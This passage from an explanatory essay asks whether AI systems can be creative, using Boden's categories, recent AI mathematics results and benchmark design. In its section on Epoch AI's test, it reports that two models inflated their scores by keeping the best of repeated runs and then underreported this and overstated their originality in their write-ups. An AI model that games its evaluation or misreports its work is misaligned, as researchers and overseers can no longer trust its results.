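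Some researchers would use invented worlds instead. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests simulating worlds with hidden laws, as well as running tests like Hassabis's. It adds that if AI systems could find simple theories in these worlds but not in real physics, the obstacle might be that the remaining physical theories are too complex or impossible to test. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) splits the reasoning behind past discoveries into four steps and tests each one separately. Invented worlds have no history that could leak into the training data, and they can be used to test the strongest modern models. But those models were trained on accounts of how Newton and Einstein succeeded, so they may use a method that nobody in an earlier century had.

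### Zahavy's argument that language models cannot "jump"

Zahavy does not expect current language models to pass this test, for reasons other than size. Following the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, he distinguishes three kinds of inference. Deduction applies a known rule to a case to get a result. Induction infers a rule from many cases and their results. Abduction proposes a cause or a new rule to explain a surprising result. Zahavy thinks that language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, and recent AI proofs in mathematics support his view of deduction. He argues that neither of these two kinds of inference could have produced the axioms of general relativity.

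A program that learns by induction, adjusting its theory to reduce its errors, needs data that the old theory gets wrong, and there was hardly any before general relativity. Newton's theory implies that all bodies fall with the same acceleration if inertial mass (resistance to acceleration) equals gravitational mass, and experiments had confirmed that equality to about one part in a billion. The one known anomaly was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had attributed to an undiscovered planet called Vulcan.

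The bending of light shows how little the data could have helped. In an elevator accelerating upwards at g, a light ray takes a time w/c to cross the width w, and in that time the floor gains on it by

½ g (w/c)²

If acceleration and gravity are equivalent, light must fall by the same amount in a stationary elevator on Earth. For an elevator three metres wide, this is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ metres, less than the width of a proton, so nobody could have noticed it and generalised from it. Astronomers first measured the bending of starlight by the Sun in 1919, four years after Einstein finished the theory.

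Deduction does not help either, because it cannot supply its own axioms. Zahavy accepts that a modern model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive the field equations. It might even avoid the mistake that led Einstein and Marcel Grossmann to reject a nearly correct version in 1913. But Zahavy argues that Einstein got the assumptions by imagining what an observer would feel in a falling or accelerating box. Language models have no such experience, so Zahavy calls them "structurally incapable" of this step and suggests connecting them to simulated worlds in which they can act.

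### Replies

Zahavy's claim about physical experience is the easiest to attack. Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, point to Max Planck, who in 1900 proposed that matter exchanges energy with radiation only in units of E = hν, where ν is the frequency and h a new constant. This was a new axiom, and no bodily sensation suggested it. Planck had found his formula for the spectrum by fitting new measurements, and he introduced the units of energy when he tried to derive it. Balani and Panda are less reliable on this history, since they say that he was reacting to the infinite energy that classical theory predicted and that there were no data to compress. But the actual history also counts against Zahavy, because the new axiom came from an attempt to explain a formula.

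Balani and Panda also summarise two earlier replies. Zheng-Xin notes that the physicist Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's field equations by a largely deductive route, starting from special relativity and quantum field theory. So general relativity does not require the elevator thought experiment. But this route wouldn't help a model with a 1911 cutoff, because quantum field theory came later. Farmer argues that most scientific abduction may need contact with the physical world, but that recognising two separately developed structures as the same thing is an exception.

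Farmer's exception seems to be the strongest reply, because it covers the step on which Zahavy's argument depends. Newton's physics has two kinds of mass that always come out equal, and the theory does not explain why. Einstein treated this as an identity instead of a coincidence. Nineteenth-century textbooks describe both masses and the experiments that compare them, so a system that had only read about them could in principle propose that they are one quantity. Zahavy could answer that physics is full of coincidences, and that Einstein needed some reason to take this one seriously when Newton's theory was working so well. That is a good point, but it concerns judgement about which ideas are worth pursuing, and does not show that such judgement needs a body or a simulator.

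The conflict between existing theories was also a kind of error signal. After 1905, special relativity allowed no influence to travel faster than light, while Newton's gravity acted instantly at any distance. Zahavy grants that an AI searching the literature for inconsistencies could plausibly find such conflicts, but says finding one is different from choosing the axioms that resolve it.

*When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato, 2026) tests part of the disagreement experimentally. A model sees part of a small mathematical structure and has to fill in the rest, under constraints that exclude the most natural answer. In the simplest case, a hidden set lies between one input and one output, and the natural guess is that it has one element. The constraints require an operation on the set that leaves the input's element in place, undoes itself when applied a second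 time, and moves at least one element. One element is too few because nothing could move, and two are too few because one must stay in place and the other then has nowhere to go. With three, the other two can swap places.

Three leading models gave the natural answer in 106 of 108 trials without the constraints, and found the correct structure in 159 of 162 trials with them. So models can give a different answer when the stated rules exclude the default one. But the researchers supplied the constraints and the form of the answer, and Zahavy had already conceded that models can work from given assumptions. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Einstein's leap also involved proposing the constraints.

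*The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) describes Zahavy's limit as still debated, because experiments have confirmed some predictions from hypotheses that Google's Co-Scientist system generated. These results show that AI systems can propose correct explanations. They don't settle whether AI systems can replace axioms, because a correct hypothesis about a drug or a gene usually leaves the axioms of biology unchanged.

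### Planets without Newton's law

Induction can go wrong even with plenty of data. In a 2025 experiment that Zahavy cites, Keyon Vafa, Sendhil Mullainathan and two colleagues trained a model on planetary orbits in many simulated solar systems that obeyed Newton's laws, to see whether it would learn the law of gravity as well as the orbits. They had the model predict the forces on the planets, then looked for the formula that best matched its predictions. Zhang Jiaxin reports that the formulas differed between solar systems and were all wrong.

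It helps to see what the model would have had to find. A planet on a circular orbit of radius r that takes a time T to go round accelerates towards its star at

a = 4π²r / T²

Kepler had found that T² = kr³, with the same k for every planet of a given star. Substituting this gives

a = 4π² / (kr²)

so a planet four times as far out accelerates one-sixteenth as much. But if one looks at a single circular orbit, any formula that gives the right acceleration at that distance will do. A law in which the pull falls as 1/r instead of 1/r² can fit the inner planet perfectly, and it goes wrong only when the same law has to cover the outer one, where it predicts a quarter instead of a sixteenth. A model that treats each case separately can therefore predict orbits well without any general law of gravity.

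Zahavy cites the experiment as evidence that inductive systems may learn shortcuts that fit the data instead of causal laws. The result is also a reason for caution about the image and language models discussed earlier, because producing valid items does not show that a model has learned the rules that make them valid. If it has not learned the rules, it is hard to see how it could deliberately change one.

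The experiment is limited evidence about today's chatbots because its model learned from orbits alone, whereas a language model has read Newton and could recall the law. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* quotes Vafa as saying there seems to be "a long way to go" even for basic mechanics, but the researchers also present their method as a way to measure improvement. Mullainathan thinks developers should judge such systems on the simplicity of their theories and the range of things they explain, as well as on the accuracy of their predictions. In the orbit experiment, such a score would favour one law for all the solar systems over a separate law for each. It would probably not have been enough for Einstein's problem, because Newton's theory was simple and explained almost everything, with Mercury's orbit the only exception.

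## Discoveries by AI in games and mathematics

Testers use historical cutoffs to keep known answers out of a model's training data. This precaution is unnecessary when an AI system discovers something nobody knew. The most famous early example is a move in a board game.

In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played move 37 on the fifth line from the edge of the board, where a professional would rarely have played. Some commentators thought it was a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game. Its developers said the network they had trained on human games gave the move a probability of about 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo chose it anyway because it had since improved by playing against itself and could search ahead. Two games later, Lee won with a move that the network rated about as unlikely.

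People usually class move 37 as exploratory because it was legal under the existing rules of Go. But the conventions of good play did change. After studying later versions of AlphaGo, professionals took up early corner invasions that teachers used to discourage. Whether AlphaGo explored the conceptual space or helped to transform it therefore depends on whether that space is the set of legal games or what professionals consider good Go. The same ambiguity affects mathematics, where the results are much more important.

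### Problems that only looked open

A proof of an open problem cannot have been copied from the training data, so it is outside that data in the weakest of the four senses, provided that the problem really was open. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes how Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, and his friend Liam Price used a language model on the problems of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed thousands of them. On Christmas morning 2025, Barreto announced an AI solution to Problem 333. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. A team led by Google DeepMind then went through 700 of the problems listed as open. It solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more.

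The risk that a proof already existed is much smaller for a famous problem that specialists have worked on for decades. Even then, solving the problem shows only that the proof as a whole is new, because the ideas it combines may all be familiar.

The search for elliptic curves of high rank shows how far a system can get with only familiar ingredients. An elliptic curve is an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b. Its rank is the number of independent starting points needed to generate all its solutions in fractions, apart from at most finitely many. Most curves have rank 0 or 1. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the record was 28 from 2006 to 2024, then 29. In August 2026, a mathematician and an engineer using AI announced curves of rank at least 30 and 31. By November, searchers had found three of rank at least 32 after checking roughly 10 billion billion curves.

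All of the new elliptic curves came from a technique that the Harvard mathematician Noam Elkies introduced in 2006, which finds curves by slicing a particular surface. One of the searchers has since found several other surfaces that also work. No person or machine has shown any sign of an idea that would settle whether ranks can grow without limit. The search is a very clear case of exploration in Boden's sense.

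### The unit distance problem

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Erdős made in 1946. He asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with spacing 1, each point away from the edge has four neighbours at distance 1, which gives about 2n pairs.

Erdős got more pairs from the grid by picking a distance that occurs in more directions and then shrinking the grid until that distance is 1. Since 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², every point away from the edges has 16 others at distance √65, and the total rises to about 8n pairs.

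The 16 directions come from the way 65 splits into factors among the Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. There, 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Taking one factor from each pair gives, for example,

(2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i

(2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i

Both results lie at distance √65 from zero. Each further prime that splits like this doubles the number of directions. Including 17 gives a distance of √1105 and 32 directions. But longer distances need a larger grid, so the gain is slow. The number of pairs grows like n^(1 + C/log log n) for some constant C, and the exponent falls towards 1 as n increases. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better, and most experts agreed.

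The model found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. Erdős had kept the Gaussian integers and added more primes, whereas the model fixed a set of primes and used larger and larger number systems. A Gaussian integer is described by two whole numbers, while a number in one of these larger systems may be described by hundreds.

Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, give a simplified proof that needs only one prime, such as 101. Among the Gaussian integers, 101 has a single pair of factors, (10 + i)(10 − i). In a suitable system with 2f whole numbers per element, it has f pairs (in a slightly generalised sense of "factor"). If each pair may be used k times, the number of directions is at least

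(k + 1)^f / h

where h, the class number, reflects how badly unique factorisation fails in that system. For the systems in the proof, h is at most r^(2f), and r stays the same however large f becomes. If k + 1 is large enough compared with r, the number of directions therefore grows exponentially with f. The number of points grows exponentially too, so the number of pairs per point is a fixed power of the number of points, which is what n^(1+δ) requires.

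Any fixed δ above zero, however small, is enough to refute the conjecture. The constants in the simplified proof give a δ of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, and the Princeton mathematician Will Sawin has since raised it to 0.014, according to OpenAI (2026).

### What the model combined and what it pushed further

Most of the ingredients of the proof already existed. It needs an endless sequence of number systems that do not become more complicated relative to their size, which comes from work by Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich in the 1960s. Other mathematicians had used such sequences to construct codes and pack spheres, and Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used a counting argument similar to the one that produces the directions. Alon and colleagues say that letting the size of the number system grow without limit is a new ingredient. Arul Shankar, one of the nine, says that swapping the roles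 of primes and systems is familiar in some parts of number theory, but that using an endless tower of systems for a problem in the plane is much less familiar.

The result looks like combination because it applies number theory to a question about points in the plane, although Erdős's own construction already used number theory implicitly. It could equally be called exploration, since the model generalised the best known construction.

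Mathematicians had a good reason not to try other number systems. Sawin explains that replacing the Gaussian integers with any other fixed system of the right kind and then increasing the distance gives exactly Erdős's bound again, so the calculation offers no sign that the choice of system matters. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample using systems of limited size, without success. He had thought of letting the size grow, but calls this "a very scary dynamic" that often fails.

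Shankar read the model's chain of thought, the working it wrote out before its answer, and reports that most of it was an attempt to build a counterexample to the widely held belief. The model wrote that the enormous size of these systems might be a source of counterexamples and not just an annoyance, and added: "Number fields deserve a closer look." This is some evidence against Franceschelli and Musolesi's argument that likely text keeps to existing rules, since nearly everything the model could have read about the conjecture presumably treated it as true. But a conjecture is a belief about what the rules allow, not a rule itself, and this one was false. The result fits Boden's account of exploratory creativity, in which surprise comes from learning what a familiar space already contained.

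The mathematicians who know the proof best disagree about how hard the step was. Melanie Matchett Wood thinks a group with the same expertise would have found a counterexample if it had spent as much time looking for one as these mathematicians spent reading the model's. Nobody had a reason to assemble such a group. Thomas Bloom, who runs the main website on Erdős's problems, says that to find it a person would have had to work seriously on the problem, try to disprove it, believe in generalising the grid, and know enough class field theory, and that few people would meet all these conditions. Shankar is more impressed and concludes that current models are "capable of having original ingenious ideas". Tsimerman warns that a proof always looks more obvious once it is finished.

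Timothy Gowers proposes a way to make the dispute more precise. He takes the difficulty of a proof to be roughly

2ᵏ + t

where k is the length in bits of the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct the proof, and t is the time this would then take. The term 2ᵏ is there because an expert without the hints could try them all. For the unit distance problem, the first hint would be to look for a counterexample, which is a single bit, though a surprising one. The next would be to generalise the standard construction. A third, which Sawin suggested, would be to use systems of increasing size but keep the primes bounded. Gowers's hunch is that the whole series is fairly short, and much shorter than for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution of a related Erdős problem, which brought unexpected tools into the field.

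Gowers's measure provides some of what people want from Boden's categories. It measures surprise relative to what experts know, without requiring anyone to decide where a conceptual space ends. It also explains why an AI system might do well here. A model that can try thousands of unpromising hints will find any proof that is ten or twelve bits away, whether or not it has good taste.

Sendhil Mullainathan, the psychologist and economist whose team ran the experiment on planetary orbits, may judge the disproof differently from the number theorist. According to Zhang Jiaxin, he calls it a real conceptual advance. He thinks the model introduced some small new abstractions rather than simply searching by brute force, but adds that, unlike Einstein, it still combined ideas from the mathematical literature.

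### Whether others now use it

This technique spread within days. Bloom, Sawin and two colleagues used related methods in *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers* (2026). The conjecture says that a set of numbers cannot have both few different sums and few different products. The set {1, 2, 3, 4} has only 7 different sums of two members but 9 products, while {1, 2, 4, 8} has 7 products but 10 sums. They found sets of real numbers for which both counts grow more slowly than the conjecture allows. The conjecture remains open for whole numbers. In July, Terence Tao posted a digest of the unit distance constructions, which *The Minkowski grid has robustly many repeated distances* (2026) cites along with the disproof.

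People did part of this work. The original proof needed many primes, but Sawin saw after reading it that one was enough. Alon and colleagues reduced the argument to two short lemmas, and their version is probably easier to borrow from. Bloom thinks the result has taught mathematicians that number theory is more relevant to such questions than they suspected. He also expects some disappointment, because a proof of the conjecture would probably have required powerful new geometric tools, and the counterexample provides none.

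### Two results from the autumn

In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. It concerns waves that focus, as sunlight does in the bright lines on the floor of a swimming pool. Sogge conjectured, roughly, that extreme focusing can last only a very short time, so a wave is usually much less concentrated than in the worst case. Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang proved the conjecture in two dimensions in 2019. The new proof covers every dimension, and its key is a new auxiliary partial differential equation, according to Yang (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, a news report based on OpenAI's own account.

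An auxiliary equation is like an extra line that students draw in a geometry problem to help them see the answer. Only some auxiliary objects become standard tools. If analysts start using this equation on other problems, it will be a better candidate for a new concept than anything in the unit distance proof, but two months is too short to tell whether they will.

In November, Anthropic and OpenAI published AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP about four hours apart. The result concerns two quantities that one can compute from a square table of numbers. For a small table whose rows are 1 2 and 3 4, the determinant is

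1·4 − 2·3 = −2

The permanent, as Gil (2026) explains in *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*, adds where the determinant subtracts:

1·4 + 2·3 = 10

In a larger table, each term multiplies one number from every row, with no two from the same column. For a table with 20 rows, the determinant and the permanent each have about 2.4 billion billion terms when written out in full. Shortcuts can compute the determinant in only thousands of steps. According to the new theorem, the permanent has no comparable shortcut that uses only additions and multiplications.

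In May, Gowers had been relieved that OpenAI's model had found a counterexample and not a proof, because a system might find a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. The proof of VP ≠ VNP is harder to attribute to luck, since it has to rule out every possible shortcut at once. Zhang (2026) reports in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* that Tom Gur, a Cambridge computer scientist, thinks the proof goes far beyond earlier techniques. Gur also says that researchers still need to find out how widely the new tools apply. The two companies' proofs share some ideas but differ at several key steps. The overlap might mean that the shared ideas were within reach of the existing literature, or only that the companies' models have similar habits, as KOMBINE found for chatbots that invent things.

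### Axioms and definitions

All these results are exploratory by definition if they are judged against the axioms and rules of inference, because mathematicians fix these in advance and a proof is valid only if it stays within them. Lean, a programming language for checking mathematics, rejects any step that its rules do not allow, so no proof it accepts can be transformational relative to those rules. Every ordinary theorem proved by a human is exploratory in the same sense.

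When people say that a mathematician transformed a subject, they usually have a new definition in mind. A definition adds nothing to what one can prove. If a textbook replaced "prime" with "whole number with exactly two divisors" throughout, every theorem would still hold. But without the concept of a prime, it would be hard to think of asking how the primes are distributed.

The unit distance proof shows how much definitions can shorten an argument. Alon and colleagues need only a few pages to present it to readers with a semester or two of graduate number theory. A computer-checked version in *Beyond the Library* (2026) takes 14,831 lines of Lean code, even though it assumes two older theorems about towers of number systems. Mathematicians have spent more than a century compressing such arguments into concepts, which probably explains much of the difference.

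It is therefore better to define Boden's space as the concepts, methods and questions that a field currently works with, and ask whether a result changed them. By that standard, the unit distance disproof changed the methods of one field a little. It corrected a belief and showed geometers a tool they had not used. As with OMEGA's transformative items, it used a new tactic under the same rules. It has not produced a new definition that other mathematicians now use.

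Daniel Litt points out that a clever argument can rarely solve a well-known problem without new theory, and that many mathematicians in his area work more on long programmes than on single problems. When he wrote in May, AI had had minimal impact there. Gowers guessed at the time that AI would soon reach a high level at building theories and formulating definitions too, so the lack of a new concept in one early proof is weak evidence about what later systems can do.

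### Solving and understanding

Solving a famous problem used to be a fairly reliable sign of new concepts. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), a declaration published on behalf of 25 Fields Medal winners, says this was "a certain sign of new insights and interesting methods". Other mathematicians would then simplify the methods, discuss them and eventually put them in textbooks. The medallists accept that AI can now solve major problems in many fields, but they describe solving problems as only a proxy for understanding, and fear that a stream of true-or-false answers could displace that understanding.

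When classifying a solution by Boden's three kinds of creativity, one can no longer assume that it contains a new idea because the problem had resisted everyone for decades. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations that describe flowing fluids, seems to be a counterexample. Mathematicians told Brumfiel (2026), for *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, that the solution was not teaching them much.

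Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replies in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that standards of understanding have always changed. Mathematicians once accepted only geometric constructions, and later came to accept symbolic calculation, numerical algorithms and computer-assisted proofs. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. He thinks it may take many mathematicians working together to interpret what an AI system produces, as it sometimes does with human work.

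Nguyen is probably right about the history, but there is still a problem with calling a proof transformational. Wiggins required the rules of a space to belong to the people who work in it, so even if a machine-written proof contains a valuable new concept, the field's space will not change until somebody reads the proof and starts using the concept. The declaration makes a similar point, that ideas conceived by AI need mathematicians willing to develop them. Whether a proof was transformational may therefore depend partly on what people do with it afterwards.

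### Inventing a training method

Results in mathematics might make AI systems look more capable than they are, because a proof can be checked exactly and with little effort. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a messier test by Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress. Epoch asked models to invent a technique for training language models, and compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention that the models had never seen. In SDPO, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips, a strong existing method to beat, and no internet access.

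After similar running times, Sol's technique achieved 15% of the human method's gain. A more generous comparison gives 35%, but Sol's technique slowed training down. Sol also seems to have got its improvement by copying earlier methods it had access to. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Fable 5 and Sol both made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best. If a method's score varies randomly between runs with standard deviation σ, the best of ten runs will average about 1.5σ above the method's true level, even if the method does nothing. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also presented the techniques as more original than they were. This is a different form of Boden's evaluation problem, because the models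 had a measure of value and gamed it.

The models' failure to find SDPO may not mean that AI can prove things but not invent them, because the mathematical successes come from long lists of problems. In May, a Google DeepMind team reported that its best agent had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems. A system with that success rate would fail about 97% of the time on a single problem chosen in advance, and Epoch AI tested the models on a single method chosen in advance. SDPO also seems, from its name, to combine two existing techniques, self-distillation and policy optimisation. If so, the models failed to find a combination, which is supposed to be the kind of creativity they are best at.

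Two newer models appeared before Epoch AI finished its report, and their training text probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model, with a technique based on a partial reconstruction of SDPO. It did not mention SDPO in its write-up, but it had searched the starting code for that name. Owen and Bye attributed its score mostly to memory. This is ordinary leakage, in which a newer model has trained on the answer and the task tests recall instead of invention.

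Neither newer model matched the original result. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad experiments. Models that were given the paper also fell short. Some of the gap in the first test must therefore come from difficulty in carrying out an idea, so Sol's 15% does not measure only how well it can think of one.

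## Where the three kinds and statistical novelty come apart

Boden's three kinds describe how an idea relates to a set of rules or to other familiar ideas, while statistical novelty describes how an output relates to a collection of examples. The two need not match. A new house in Wright's Prairie style is exploratory even if a model trained on his designs would be likely to produce houses like it. Some researchers nonetheless write as if combination stays close to a model's training data, exploration goes a little further, and transformation leaves the training distribution altogether. *CreativeBench* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro had improved at problems that need combination but had become slightly worse at those that need exploration. It explains this by saying that exploration requires a leap into "low-probability regions of the model's prior", which Boden's definition does not require.

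The table gives an example of each of Boden's kinds for each of the four ways a single output can be outside the training distribution. (Benchmarks usually apply the phrase to a whole set of test problems.) The last row contains outputs that are not outside the distribution in any of these ways.

| Relation to the training data | Combinational | Exploratory | Transformational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing from the training set | A drone that grooms whales | A Prairie House that Wright never drew | The benzene ring, for a model trained on chemistry from before 1865 |
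| Improbable or untypical | Sleep as a knitter, for a model that has not read *Macbeth* | Seven adjectives before one noun | An atonal piece, for a model trained almost entirely on tonal music |
| Outside the support | Black and white stripes, if the source makes only plain black and plain white pictures | The rank of a matrix with six rows, if the source makes only problems with three or four | A ring molecule, if the source draws only open chains |
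| Outside the region the examples span | A car that walks on eight tentacles, if the examples are cars and octopuses | A melody in C major that is longer than any in the training set | Ord's circular ripples, if every measurement lies on one line |
| None of these | Sleep as a knitter, for a model that has read *Macbeth* | A famous Prairie House, for a model trained on Wright's designs | Non-Euclidean geometry, for a model that has read mathematics textbooks |

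Every cell has an example, so neither an output's row nor its column determines the other. Dickens called Scrooge "a squeezing, wrenching, grasping, scraping, clutching, covetous old sinner". Boden counts this as exploring English grammar, which had always allowed seven adjectives before a noun, though few readers had noticed. For the walking car, suppose we describe each object by two numbers, one for whether it is a car and one for how many limbs it has. An ordinary car is (1, 0) and an octopus is (0, 8). Weighted averages of the two lie on the line between them, at points such as (0.5, 4), and never reach the walking car at (1, 8).

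The row for the support uses only artificial sources because nobody knows which texts human writers could never produce. The table also leaves out value, which an output must have for Boden to call it creative.

### Noise

At a high enough temperature, a language model picks tokens almost evenly from its whole vocabulary. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, each token then has about 17 bits of surprise, compared with only a few for a token of ordinary prose. The text appears nowhere in the training data and is much less probable than any real poem of the same length, but it is worthless, so it belongs to none of Boden's three kinds.

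Boden thought that random processes alone could produce only curiosities, because an idea can surprise us deeply only against a background of constraints. But she thought chance could help. One of her examples is a jazz drummer with Tourette's syndrome, whose tics made his drumsticks sound at unexpected moments. He was skilled enough to build these sounds into improvisations he would not otherwise have thought of.

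A tester can exclude noise by counting only outputs that obey stated rules, as Nagarajan and colleagues did with their puzzles, where software can check whether an answer is valid. No such software exists for prose, where noise is often subtler than random tokens. *Death of the Novel(ty)* quotes a passage by GPT-5 in which somebody prays "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs". The phrase is grammatical and unusual, but a professional writer thought it did not fit the passage. In passages by OLMo models, the more unusual an expression was, the less likely professional writers were to think it made sense in context. Published human fiction showed no such pattern.

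### A famous rule change, repeated

Dropping Euclid's parallel axiom is one of Boden's standard examples of transformation. It leads to non-Euclidean geometries, in which a line has either many parallels through a given point outside it or none. A chatbot can explain these geometries, but so many textbooks describe them that the explanation is about as close to the training data as anything a chatbot writes. The idea is transformational relative to Euclid's rules, but the chatbot learned it in training, so explaining it transforms nothing and is not even P-creative in Boden's terms.

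The solution is to judge the output against the rules the model had already learned, not against Euclid's. A model trained on accounts of every revolution in mathematics and physics has learned the new rules along with the old ones, so in those fields it can transform the rules only by going beyond what anyone has done. A model trained on less of this history has more opportunities for transformation, which is a reason to use models with historical cutoffs despite their weakness and the risk of leakage.

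### The same problem, only longer

Suppose a model learns addition from sums with up to 20 digits and then has to add two numbers with 1,000 digits. The long sum has zero probability under the training distribution and is far longer than any example, but it needs only the rules children learn, which are to add each column and carry. Kekulé's ring is very close to molecules that fit the old rules. Removing a hydrogen atom from each end of a six-carbon chain with alternating double and single bonds, then joining the ends, gives benzene. By most measures of distance, the long sum is further from the training examples than the ring is from those earlier molecules, although only the ring broke a rule.

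Failing the long sum would not show much about creativity either. A model that gets each column right 99.9% of the time, with independent errors, will get all 1,000 right only 37% of the time. The task hardly counts as exploratory, because exploration in Boden's sense teaches the explorer something about a conceptual space, and a longer sum teaches nothing about addition.

When a short program generates the problems, as in OMEGA, a tester can easily see that the rules have not changed and can report results on longer problems separately. With other problems, someone has to judge whether the old method still works. Sometimes a problem is too long for the old method and the solver needs another tactic, though it may be a textbook one, like the substitution that solves OMEGA's quintic.

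### New in history and perfectly ordinary

There are about 55 trillion ways to choose eight ingredients from a list of 200. If people had cooked ten billion of these combinations, they would have tried about one in 5,500. Someone who replaces the carrots in a complicated stew with parsnips may therefore be making a dish that nobody has made before, but it is still a typical stew, just as a new sequence of coin tosses is statistically ordinary.

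In 1994 Boden called new combinations "improbabilist" creativity and ideas that the old rules could not generate "impossibilist", and pointed out that an idea of either type may be new in history or new only to the person who has it. She also thought historical novelty was partly an accident, because floods, wars, fashions and rivalries affect which ideas survive. Since some ideas are lost, no search of the surviving record can establish that an idea is new in history.

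One could instead measure how far apart the combined ideas are, as Schapiro and colleagues do in KOMBINE. Their ranking of models hardly changes when they calculate the distances with a different embedding model. But a large distance does not show that a combination is new in history.

Measures of unusualness also miss good ideas. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, about a quarter of the expressions that writers judged creative were more probable than average. One, from a human author, was "Even when you're here, you're not here", which consists of some of the most common words in English. The writer who marked it liked how it conveyed the narrator's emotional distance from his partner.

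### Value

A poem's probability does not measure its quality. Great poems and spectacularly bad ones are both rare, so no probability threshold can separate them, and a tester needs a judge.

*Death of the Novel(ty)* describes paying professional writers about $100 each to mark ten passages of some 400 words. Three writers marked each batch, which comes to about $30 a passage, or $300,000 for 10,000 passages. Language models are much cheaper, but they were a poor substitute. On a scale from 0 to 100 for agreement with the writers, GPT-5 scored 41 at picking out novel expressions, where random choices scored 10, and 14 at picking out expressions that did not fit their context, where random choices scored 2. It was therefore worse at judging whether expressions fit their context, which statistical measures of novelty cannot do.

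Every judge also has the standards of a particular time and place, which may be wrong for a new kind of work. Boden discusses AM, a program by Douglas Lenat that began with 100 concepts from set theory and 300 rules of thumb for changing and evaluating them. It arrived at prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture, but it was often wrong about which ideas were interesting, and critics objected that it could not change its criteria. *Beyond Fixed Representations* likewise holds that open-ended intelligence has to extend its own criteria of evaluation. A fixed judge therefore works least well for transformation, where new work may need new standards.

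### Whose rules, and whose data

Harmony teachers tell students who write in the style of Bach to avoid parallel fifths between voices. Rock guitarists play parallel fifths all the time, because sliding from one power chord to another produces them. A model trained on rock recordings will give parallel fifths a high probability and a correct Bach chorale a very low one. The same few bars can therefore break a community's rules and fit a dataset well.

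Human judges differ in the same way. *Evaluating AI Musical Creativity* (Rossignol, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) gives the example of a professional jazz musician who finds a model's jazz unoriginal but is impressed by its hip-hop, because they rarely hear hip-hop.

A tester can avoid the mismatch by naming the community first and then using only its data. This is feasible for Bach chorales, whose rules are in textbooks. It is much harder for pop music, where the conventions are loose and keep changing, and impossible with leading models, whose training data are unpublished. Even a well-defined community may not agree on whether a regularity is a rule or a habit, as with the open chains of nineteenth-century chemistry. The rules can also change after a model's knowledge cutoff, since a field may take years to adopt a new idea.

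### The same drawing by different routes

Boden cites evidence that four-year-olds cannot draw a one-armed man on purpose, whereas ten-year-olds deliberately omit, repeat or distort parts of a figure. A one-armed man drawn by a three-year-old is therefore probably a mistake, but a ten-year-old may draw the same man as a joke. The three-legged trousers that Kamb and Ganguli's networks produced are more like the three-year-old's drawing. A fashion designer could draw identical trousers to make a point, and a test based only on the picture would give both the same score.

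Boden's three kinds of creativity depend partly on how an output was produced. In her 2016 book, quoted by Carrigan, Boden writes that the three types involve "different psychological mechanisms". Franceschelli and Musolesi think that one needs only the output to identify the form of creativity. They are right that one can tell from the output whether a stated set of rules allows it. But one cannot tell from the output whether its maker dropped a rule, never knew the rule, or reached the result by some other route, as Gelernter's program did with Pappus's proof.

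Testers can also look at the process by reading a model's written reasoning, as Shankar did for the unit distance problem, or by asking the model to state a rule before breaking it. This takes expert time, and the written reasoning may not reflect what the network computed. An agent also gives testers more to classify because it takes many steps, and a step can be creative even if the product is not. Franceschelli and Musolesi compare an agent to a chef who invents a new way to cut carrots and then serves an ordinary stew.

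Some philosophers think no inspection of this kind could be enough. In *Rule-Bound Creativity and the Art of Artificial Intelligence*, Thomson-Jones (2026) accepts that artists can be creative while following strict rules, but argues that this requires agency, and that generative AI only models some of agency's functions. Boden thought science could settle whether a computer might appear creative, but that whether it could really be creative was a question for philosophy.

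### Scoring a piece of music

Rossignol and colleagues run into most of these difficulties when they try to measure the creativity of AI-generated music. They propose separate formulas for value, novelty and surprise, but have not yet tested them against listeners' judgements.

One of their measures of value uses emotion. It divides a piece into short segments, estimates how positive (v) and how intense (a) the emotion in each segment is, and averages

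√(v² + a²)

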